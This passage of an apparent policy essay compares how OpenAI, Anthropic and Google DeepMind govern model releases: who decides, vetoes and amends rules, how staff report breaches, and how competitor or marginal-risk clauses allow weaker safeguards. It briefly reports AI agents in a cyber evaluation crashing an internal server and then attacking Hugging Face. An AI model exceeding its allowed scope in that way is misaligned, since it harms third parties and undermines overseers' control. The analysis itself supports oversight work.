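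The policy calls for security near SL4 across the industry but doesn't oblige Anthropic to provide it. This gap now matters in practice because Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the recommended standards, so it may have to acknowledge a shortfall publicly.

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise because of what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

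Google takes a similar view of security. Its security levels are recommendations to the whole field, and it thinks they will achieve little unless everyone adopts them. By contrast, it has to find the residual risk acceptable before releasing a model that has reached a misuse CCL. Google can use less than the recommended security level if it considers its security adequate for other reasons, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Google can therefore depart from the Level 4 security it recommends for a model that fully automates AI research.

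If several companies have equally capable models, one company's security has limited value, because a thief can rob the least secure of them. This argument doesn't apply to a company whose model is more capable than any other, since thieves can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Stealing the model would also do the most damage in that case.

The requirement to sufficiently minimise risk and the security practices in OpenAI's framework apply to OpenAI itself, although it can adjust its safeguards in response to rivals under certain conditions. The framework has no separate set of recommendations for the industry, and OpenAI puts most of its proposals for others in policy papers. In one, it asks governments to require developers, companies that host models and their users to secure the systems they control. In another, it promises to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with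 or without government support. On paper, OpenAI binds itself to more than Anthropic does for the most advanced models, but to a standard that is harder to fail.

### How much to leave to judgement

OpenAI said version 2 had stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks in practice. ailabwatch agreed that the new framework was clearly better than the old one, but objected that it didn't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. Sufficiently minimizing risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous ability, the post pointed out, so readers learn almost nothing from the phrase about what High requires in particular. The post also noted that OpenAI could satisfy the framework with an unspecified subset of its claims.

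Both descriptions are partly right. Version 2 is much clearer about what kinds of evidence count, which makes it harder for OpenAI to present a weak test as a strong one. But it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The framework would allow OpenAI to set the threshold for jailbreak testers' effort at ten hours or ten thousand.

There are good reasons to leave some of this to judgement. Safeguards and attacks change quickly, and Anthropic found that a fixed list of controls was too rigid. Google says that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that some of its assessments will be subjective. Nobody can currently measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so if a rule required that chance to stay below one in a million, staff would have to guess whether they had met it. A public pass mark could also encourage a company to tune its safeguards to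 the test.

Safety-critical industries have dealt with a similar problem through safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). But OpenAI has warned that safety cases are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers can't fully anticipate.

These are good arguments against one permanent number for all models, but much weaker arguments against setting and publishing a standard for each release. OpenAI could announce before testing that, say, ten skilled testers with 500 hours each must fail to find a jailbreak that works across most dangerous biology questions. It could change the figure for the next model, and readers could see whether the standard had become stricter or more lenient. OpenAI already sets efficacy thresholds internally, so the main extra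 step would be to publish them, leaving out any details that would help attackers.

OpenAI has also shown it can write rules with a clear test for failure. Under the monitoring system it introduced in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Anyone with the logs could check whether they complied. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

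OpenAI's compliance document also goes further than the Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For a filter, one such condition might be a jailbreak that works for more than a week. If OpenAI published these conditions with each system card, outsiders would know in advance what evidence should make it reconsider a release.

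## Who decides

None of the three standards for safeguards is precise enough to settle a close case, so the outcome depends a lot on who applies them. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides after an internal group gives advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Google DeepMind's framework requires approval from an "appropriate governance function" but doesn't identify which body that is.

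These arrangements give people different kinds of power. A chief executive can ignore advice. A joint decision needs both people to agree, so either can block a release. Someone with a veto can also block a release, but usually only after others have settled the plan. The power to reverse a decision is weaker than a veto because the people who hold it must first find out about the release, and by then users may have had the model for weeks.

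### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of leaders from several parts of the company. It approves OpenAI's threat models and decides whether the framework covers a particular model when this is unclear. Once it has the reports on a model that has crossed a threshold, it can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

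The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who also decides whether to accept any residual risk. The framework says leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so the SAG has no power to "filibuster". Under this wording, the chief executive could release a model before the SAG had met, which goes further than preventing a filibuster. OpenAI could have prevented delay by giving the SAG a deadline.

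The best argument for this rule is that it makes one person clearly answerable for the outcome. Speed is a weaker argument because the framework already lets the SAG fast-track urgent reports while its chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and OpenAI says it wants a mix of continuity and fresh perspectives. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, so the SAG's official advice could differ from what most members think. If some members objected to a release, leadership could replace all of them within a year by letting their terms expire, which gives members who want to stay some reason to keep their objections mild.

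### OpenAI's board committee

Under the Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. If necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

The committee now has more power than the April 2025 framework describes. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, these let the committee require safety measures up to and including halting a release. Directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial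 interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had "sort of formally requested a delay" of models on two occasions. He also said that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and he reported no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee can affect release dates. But the public doesn't know what the concerns were, or whether OpenAI would have accepted a very expensive delay.

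It is also unclear how much the committee can find out for itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had dedicated staff. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions the veto covers. When the campaign published its review in September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both may have to halt a product while also being responsible for its commercial success.

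The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he probably meets the restructuring agreements' requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The appointment matters more than most because a committee without its own staff depends on its members' expertise to question what management tells it.

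### Anthropic's two signatures

At Anthropic, subject-matter experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has much more authority than the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The RSO is responsible for approving relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, reviewing major contracts for consistency with Anthropic's policy, and making judgement calls on what the policy means. But the RSO is a member of staff, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints or can remove this person, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. The policy seems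 to require both of them to approve a release, so the RSO's independence is very important.

After approving a report, the two must promptly send it, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Neither body normally has to approve the report, but both must when marginal-risk reasoning plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

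The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was "major". If the chief executive and the RSO make that judgment, they decide whether their own reasoning needs anyone else's approval. The board and LTBT would see the report afterwards and could object to the classification, but the model might already be in use by then.

### Google's unnamed function

Google's rule appears stricter than OpenAI's. Google can go ahead only if the governance function accepts the residual risk, and the framework has no provision for the chief executive to override that decision. But the framework doesn't specify who belongs to the function, so the chief executive might be a member.

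Google DeepMind (2025) was more specific in version 2.0, an earlier version of the framework. It gave three examples of bodies that would approve its response plans when a model got close to a threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. But the list was worded with "such as" and "and/or", so the company could still choose which body approved a plan. A separate rule assigned the review of safety cases before general release to an unnamed "corporate governance body".

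The councils' roles were not entirely clear either. The framework listed the AGI Safety Council, led by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, among the bodies that could approve a plan, but two months later a company blog post described the council as making recommendations (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Google removed all three names in version 3.0, in September 2025. Version 3.1 added a three-sentence section on governance, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" but describes none of them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher's post, objects that readers still can't tell who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

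Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1 of the framework, names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors, which only offers perspectives and recommendations. The forum is therefore probably the governance function for releases, but the framework doesn't confirm this, and Google could give the role to another body without amending the framework.

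| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | SAG | Internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders | AGI Futures Council, on long-term questions |
| Decision | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and RSO together | Unnamed governance function, probably the Launch Review forum |
| Veto | Safety and Security Committee, under the restructuring agreements | Board and LTBT, only if marginal-risk reasoning plays a major role | None beyond the function's own approval |
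| Later reversal | Board | Not in the policy | Not in the framework |

OpenAI's framework differs in stating that reversing a release decision is part of the board's job, though a company's board can usually overrule its managers even if the safety framework doesn't mention it.

### When the chief executive disagrees with the reviewers

Suppose a new model can help novices make a known pathogen, and testers keep finding jailbreaks that work on most of the dangerous questions they try. The internal reviewers conclude that the safeguards are insufficient, but the chief executive thinks the reviewers are being too cautious and wants to release the model that week.

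At OpenAI, the chief executive can release a model even if the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends against it. The framework forbids releasing a model with High capability without sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Critics would therefore struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its own rule.

The Safety and Security Committee could stop the release before Friday if it knew about the dispute, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the committee that the chief executive has overruled the SAG. Kolter mentioned a "final review" by the committee in his testimony, so it probably looks at important models before they are released. If it learned of the dispute only after Friday, the board could still order OpenAI to withdraw the model. Withdrawing it would protect against later attackers, but not against someone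 who already had the instructions.

OpenAI has to document the SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees who requested the summary would probably learn of the disagreement. OpenAI would give the public its reasons for the release, but it doesn't promise to disclose that its advisers had objected.

At Anthropic, the outcome would depend on the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the RSO agreed with the reviewers, the release shouldn't go ahead. The chief executive might try to replace the RSO, which the policy doesn't forbid, but the board would probably notice. If the RSO sided with the chief executive, Anthropic could release the model on Friday over the reviewers' objections.

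If the decision was part of a Risk Report, the board and the LTBT would promptly receive the reviewers' feedback without having to ask for it, which is an advantage over OpenAI's framework. However, the policy doesn't explicitly require the same package of documents for a release between reports. The LTBT's regular briefings cover evaluations and safeguards, so it might hear of the dispute that way, but the policy sets no deadline.

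Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would each have to approve a decision to go ahead if the chief executive's argument that rivals already sell equally dangerous models played a major role in it.

At Google, the reviewers' finding blocks the release if they make up the governance function. If they are instead a safety team that reports to that function, the function could hear the chief executive's case and overrule them. Google's framework doesn't require the company to tell its staff, the board or the public about the dispute. Google's aim of warning governments about unmitigated risks probably wouldn't apply either, because the governance function would have accepted the risk.

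Under the frameworks alone, OpenAI's chief executive has the most discretion. The restructuring agreements reduce that discretion considerably by giving OpenAI's committee a veto. Unlike the veto held by Anthropic's board and LTBT, it applies whichever argument management uses, but it works only if the committee hears about the problem in time. Google's internal check might be the strongest of the three or fairly weak, and outsiders can't tell which.

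### Decisions that nobody sends upwards

Release decisions have a formal route to senior leadership, but much of the damage in the Hugging Face breach followed from smaller decisions during testing. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

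Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. A veto over releases is not much help, though, if staff don't recognise or report a warning sign. The framework's fast track could have brought the matter to the SAG if someone had realised that a severe risk might be developing.

Anthropic's and Google's documents have a similar gap, since neither specifies who must stop a test that is going wrong. Anthropic's RSO approves "relevant" development decisions, and Google's governance function reviews high-risk internal use of some models. OpenAI's August monitoring rules, with their 30-minute deadline, probably address this problem better than another committee would, because they give the decision to people who are watching the system at the time.

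### Changing the rules

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews proposed amendments to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive can therefore rewrite rules that are supposed to constrain their own decisions, perhaps even while losing an argument under those rules, though the board can reverse the change. OpenAI has to review the framework at least once a year but doesn't have to change it.

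OpenAI has a more formal process for updating the separate document it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Its lawyers oversee updates, and OpenAI has to present material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. Both bodies receive the updates "for oversight", so they don't necessarily have to approve them. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, whereas the Preparedness Framework has no publication deadline.

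Anthropic divides the power more widely. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. The company still revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. The LTBT can't veto amendments, so the board could remove the LTBT's right to approve reports that rely on marginal-risk reasoning, as long as it consulted the LTBT first and Anthropic published the change.

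Google's "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each updated version and the assessment behind it, but the framework doesn't say who makes the final decision. Google also loosened the schedule slightly in April 2026, when version 3.1 replaced version 3.0's commitment to update the framework at least once a year with a commitment only to review it.

### Reporting and checking breaches

OpenAI's employees can report possible violations of the framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI has committed to tracking and investigating these reports, and to taking proportionate action if they are right. The framework itself doesn't specify who receives a report or when the board hears about it.

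Anthropic sets out much more of the process in its policy:

- Staff can report anonymously, and can choose between the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO.
- If the report is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member.
- The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate.
- If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public.
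- Anthropic must protect people who report from retaliation, and can't use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

These rules address a conflict of interest, because the RSO approves decisions, interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it. There is no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. The board should still learn of such a complaint from the quarterly updates, but perhaps three months after the employee made it.

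Google's framework doesn't describe any way for staff to report a breach. Google may well have general channels for this, but an employee wouldn't learn from the framework which one to use.

A reporting channel is only useful if people can recognise a breach. An OpenAI employee who saw the chief executive overrule the Safety Advisory Group could report it, but an investigator could reasonably answer that the framework allows the chief executive to do so. At Anthropic, a release without the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval would be a much clearer violation.

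Only Anthropic commits to having an outsider check compliance with its framework. This annual review should show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a decision and whether the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the documents, but Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result. OpenAI requires outside audits of its security controls, which wouldn't show whether its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed a model. Google assesses its own adherence at least once a year and sends the assessment to its governance bodies.

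Regulators provide another check, but it applies unevenly. OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it fails to follow its compliance document. Not For Private Gain points out that this document omits the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance, and a regulator might argue that this brings in the SAG's role. If that argument fails, OpenAI could bypass the SAG without breaking any rule the state can enforce. Google doesn't appear to have written a separate compliance document, so regulators may apply its main framework instead. They would then have to decide whether the "appropriate" function had approved a release, even though the framework doesn't specify which function that is.

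## The competitor clause

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements because of what a rival has done. This competitor clause is in section 4.3 of version 2, from April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk", which means the risk that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already create. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's badly protected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI may prevent fewer attacks than they otherwise would.

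Anthropic and Google also take rivals into account. Anthropic has changed its position on this twice since 2023, and its current policy requires it to slow down when it is ahead. Google treats other companies' public models as one factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

### What OpenAI's clause allows

The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

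- OpenAI assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

These terms limit OpenAI. A rival's careless release in biology wouldn't justify weaker safeguards in cybersecurity. OpenAI can't lower its safeguards to the rival's level, and it can't make the change in secret. It also can't act on a rumour, so its safeguards should stay as they are if it is unsure how well a rival has protected a model.

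But OpenAI's own staff would grade the rival's model, compare the two sets of safeguards and estimate the effect on overall risk, and the clause doesn't require an outsider to check any of this. OpenAI would have to share information to support its claim to be more protective, but the clause doesn't specify with whom, or how much more protective OpenAI has to be. If a rival's safeguards stopped 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own from 95% to 25% and still be more protective. It would then only have to judge that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased.

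The clause oddly covers systems a rival has developed but not released. OpenAI's list of changes in version 2 mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system, which fits the reasoning better. Terrorists can't use a model that a rival keeps to itself, so it gives OpenAI no reason to relax safeguards against misuse. An unreleased model can still raise the risk to the world, because someone might steal it or it might act against its developer's wishes, but weaker safeguards at OpenAI would usually add to that risk.

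The clause also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards for Critical systems, although ailabwatch noted that version 2 didn't specify what safeguards those systems would need.

The clause has no end date either. If the rival improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own stronger. But OpenAI doesn't promise to restore its earlier safeguards if the rival withdraws its model, even though the reason for the change would be gone.

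### Weighing rivals in an ordinary release

Under a less noticed line in section 4.2 that may matter more in practice, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. To do this, it reviews other companies' released models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. The SAG also considers the model's capabilities, the associated risks and how well the safeguards work.

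None of the competitor clause's conditions applies to this review. The SAG doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously, OpenAI doesn't have to announce that rivals affected the outcome, and OpenAI's safeguards don't have to be better than its rivals' safeguards.

Suppose OpenAI requires its monitors to catch 99% of harmful requests about pathogens, and a rival releases an equally capable model with hardly any monitoring. If OpenAI lowered its requirement to 90% under the competitor clause, it would have to tell the public. But OpenAI sets these requirements separately for each deployment and doesn't promise to publish them. The SAG could accept 90% for the next model, partly because the rival had already raised the baseline risk, and OpenAI wouldn't have to call this an adjustment.

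OpenAI could reasonably answer that the competitor clause is for changing the standard, while the SAG's review of rivals is only background for applying it. The framework also doesn't specify whether the baseline should make the SAG stricter or more lenient, and the SAG might conclude that a more dangerous world calls for more caution. This would be a good answer if the standard were precise, but the standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so outsiders would struggle to tell a lower standard from a lenient application of the old one.

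If a rival's model was the deciding factor in a major deployment decision, OpenAI should probably disclose this in the system card, because it promises to publish decisive context. OpenAI could leave this out if the rival's model was only one consideration among several.

### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

No news report up to late 2026 describes OpenAI invoking the competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that it hasn't done so, because using the clause requires a public acknowledgement and journalists would probably notice one. But the clause doesn't specify where the acknowledgement has to appear, and journalists might miss a sentence deep in a system card.

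In its most important public decision of the year, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity in September and announced that the model required stronger safeguards rather than weaker ones. This decision doesn't show how much weight the SAG gives to rivals in ordinary reviews, which can happen without any announcement. OpenAI may change or remove the competitor clause when it finishes the rewrite that Axios reported in August.

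### Anthropic's changing position

OpenAI wasn't the first to give itself this kind of permission. Anthropic had done so six months earlier, after first rejecting the idea.

In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic allowed that a model might later need fewer protections, for instance because society had better defences against biological attacks or because dangerous information had become easier to find. But it wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models shouldn't count towards this. If their models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one too. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", a phrase OpenAI later used to explain why it would stay more protective than its rivals.

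The 2023 policy did have an emergency exception. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments and presented its case publicly as far as possible. Under this exception, Anthropic would have accepted more risk from its own models to stop someone else, rather than argued that their marginal risk was too small to matter.

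By October 2024 Anthropic had accepted the argument it rejected a year earlier. A footnote in version 2.0 of its policy covers the case where another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little extra risk by doing so. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

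Anthropic attached this footnote to its rule on amending the policy, which suggests that it would have treated lowering its safeguards as a policy change. If so, the board would have had to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and Anthropic would have had to publish it before it took effect. OpenAI's clause has no such requirements. But Anthropic didn't promise to stay more protective than the rival, and it could lower its safeguards when the rival was only close to a threshold.

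#### The duties in Appendix A

The footnote is gone from the current policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and Anthropic explained in the same document that the total risk depends on what several developers do. The appendix in version 3.4 makes Anthropic's duties depend on what its competitors are doing:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
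- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and will delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's measure is a significant improvement on its own, and it could adopt the measure at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to do at least as well, but won't necessarily delay.

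All three duties in Appendix A push Anthropic to be more careful, whereas OpenAI's clause only allows OpenAI to be less careful. Appendix A also covers different situations, and it has no duty for the case OpenAI was worried about, in which a close rival has a dangerous model and weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't need permission to be less careful in that case because it no longer promises to hold its models to an acceptable level of absolute risk whatever others do.

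The appendix requires Anthropic to match its competitors' safeguards only if it can show that all of those competitors are careful. If four other companies had models at this level, and three had excellent safeguards but the fourth was careless, Anthropic wouldn't have to match the three. It would only have to make an effort to adopt their better measures where these were affordable.

The two companies also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it can relax its safeguards, so when it doesn't know, the stricter rule should stay in place. Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that others are careful. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. When it doesn't know, it may have no duty to delay,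 though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

The duty to delay when Anthropic leads is still unusual, because neither OpenAI nor Google promises to use a lead for safety. But the duty lasts only as long as the lead, so it doesn't require Anthropic to fall behind. If Anthropic is four months ahead of everyone else and spends four months trying to make its model safe, it has used up its lead and no longer has to delay, even if the work failed.

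The clause probably didn't apply in November 2026, when Anthropic said it had met the threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week later. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is lower than Anthropic's threshold, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI was about to cross Anthropic's. But Anthropic would have had difficulty claiming clear evidence that no competitor would reach its threshold soon.

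#### Saying so when rivals are the excuse

Anthropic can still use marginal-risk reasoning to justify going ahead, and its rules for disclosing this are the most detailed of the three companies'. They apply if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and if it is justifying its decision partly by the risk that other systems pose anyway. Its Risk Report then has to cover:

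- how its capabilities and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors
- how these comparisons affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Because both conditions must hold, Anthropic could rely on its rivals' models without publishing this analysis if it judged the industry-wide risk to be only moderate. It would still have to acknowledge any significant absolute risk from its own models.

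### Google's ordinary factor

Google has no separate competitor clause, but under version 3.1 of its framework, staff can consider other companies' public models when they assess misuse risk. If another public model has reached the same capability level and has less effective safeguards, releasing Google's model is "less likely to materially increase risk".

This is close to the SAG's review of baseline risk at OpenAI. Google doesn't have to confirm the comparison to any stated standard, announce that it relied on the comparison, or stay more protective than the other company. Google's general test also points towards marginal risk because it considers the added likelihood of harm, so a model that adds little to what attackers can already do may pass with weak safeguards.

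Google applies similar reasoning to its recommended security levels when public models with weaker security are about as capable as its own.

However, Google draws a distinction that OpenAI doesn't. Google lists other companies' public models as a factor for misuse, but not for AI research and misalignment. This makes sense because a terrorist who can use one company's model may not need another's, whereas a misaligned model at a rival would add to the danger from one inside Google. OpenAI's competitor clause covers all its Tracked Categories, including AI self-improvement, and applies the same conditions to each.

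### How the provisions compare

| Provision | What triggers it | Effect | Main condition | What the public learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Looser restrictions | Consultation with governments | The case for it, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Lower safeguards | A significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate | The overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's |
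| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Lower safeguards in that area | No meaningful increase in risk, and still more protective than the rival | That OpenAI has made the change |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Any SAG assessment of safeguards | Not specified | None | Reasoning for major deployments |
| Anthropic, Appendix A | Anthropic leads, competitors are careful, or one has a better safeguard | More caution, sometimes delay | Clear or strong evidence | No separate rule |
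| Anthropic, Risk Reports | High industry-wide risk, and partial reliance on marginal risk | Permission to go ahead | Board and LTBT approval if the role is major | Comparison with rivals, its role, the benefits and Anthropic's advocacy |
| Google, version 3.1 | Another public model is similarly capable | Weaker safeguards may be enough | Residual risk is acceptable | No rule |

All three companies now let rivals' behaviour affect how much risk they accept. OpenAI's clause also promises that the company will remain more protective than the rival and provide evidence of it. Neither Anthropic nor Google has made that promise for cases where the rival is careless.

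That promise gives OpenAI a minimum standard, but one that depends on the rival's safeguards. Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections against known biological and chemical weapons regardless of what anyone else does. If a competitor released, without safeguards, a model that could help novices make a known pathogen, OpenAI's clause would require it only to have some safeguards. Anthropic would have to amend its policy before going below ASL-3. Google would have no fixed minimum, but its reviewers would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable.

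OpenAI also has to disclose less than Anthropic. It must acknowledge the adjustment, but it doesn't have to say how dangerous the overall situation has become. A company could truthfully announce that a small change had no meaningful effect on risk while privately believing that the industry as a whole was heading for disaster, and Anthropic's rules are designed to make that harder.

### The marginal-risk argument

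All these permissions rest on roughly the same argument:

1. A rival offers a model that is about as dangerous as the company's own, with weaker safeguards.
2. People who want to cause harm can use the rival's model if the company's own model refuses to help.
3. Relaxing the company's safeguards would therefore cause little extra harm.
4. Strict safeguards have costs. They get in the way of legitimate users, and they may slow down a company that would otherwise do useful safety research.
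5. A company should judge its safeguards by the difference they make to the total risk in the world.

If all five points are true, the company should relax its safeguards. The argument has some merit. Stopping scientists from asking a model about material that anyone can find in a library would make little sense, and a powerful model that anyone can download might eventually make safeguards similarly pointless. Anthropic's collective action problem is a version of this argument applied to whole companies instead of single safeguards.

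But most of the premises are weaker than they look.

#### Whether attackers can really switch

The rival's model may not be a good substitute for OpenAI's. The High category covers a wide range of ability, from models that have just reached the threshold to models that are almost Critical. The clause could apply when the rival's model is at the bottom of that range and OpenAI's is at the top, which would give attackers a good reason to prefer OpenAI's. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in that case, but only if its staff recognise the difference in ability.

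Even equally capable models can add to each other's risk. In an invented example, the rival's model helps 60 out of 100 would-be attackers, while OpenAI's model helps 10 with strict safeguards and would help 40 with relaxed ones. If an attacker's success with one model is independent of success with the other, 64 attackers get help from at least one model under the strict safeguards (100 − 100 × 0.4 × 0.9) and 76 under the relaxed ones (100 − 100 × 0.4 × 0.6). Relaxing the safeguards would therefore help 12 more attackers, even though OpenAI would still be clearly more protective than its rival.

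If everyone who could get help from OpenAI's relaxed model could also get it from the rival, the total would be 60 either way, and relaxing would do no harm. The truth is probably in between. There should be a lot of overlap, because someone who can get past good safeguards can usually get past bad ones. But some attackers might have access to only one model, and others might use both, perhaps planning with one and solving laboratory problems with the other.

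The example also shows that a company could easily pass the "more protective than the rival" test while failing the "no meaningful increase in risk" test. Outsiders are more likely to be able to check the first.

The argument for relaxing safeguards is also much stronger when the rival has published its model's weights, because attackers will be able to use that model for years. A rival that runs the model on its own servers could fix its safeguards soon afterward, and a company that had relaxed its own in the meantime would then be the easier target. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

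#### Whether a company can check a rival's safeguards

OpenAI can test a rival's public model with the same dangerous questions and jailbreaks it uses on its own models. These tests would show fairly well how often the model refuses, but not whether the rival detects suspicious accounts, how quickly its staff respond, or whether it has reported a user to the police. A rival that relies on monitoring might therefore look much less careful than it is.

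The problem is worse for models the rival hasn't released. OpenAI would have to depend on what the rival chose to publish, and the rival would be unlikely to publish anything detailed enough to prove that its own safeguards were weak.

OpenAI would also benefit commercially from finding that the rival was careless. Under pressure to release a model, some of its staff will probably interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that allows the release, even if they are honest.

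OpenAI must confirm the facts rigorously, and it could ask an independent organisation to compare the two companies. An assessor with access to both would be much better placed than either company to make the comparison. But the clause doesn't require an independent assessment, and confidentiality agreements might prevent the assessor from using what it learned at one company to judge the other. Publishing the evidence is also difficult, because a detailed account of how to get past the rival's safeguards would help attackers.

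#### Whether standards keep falling

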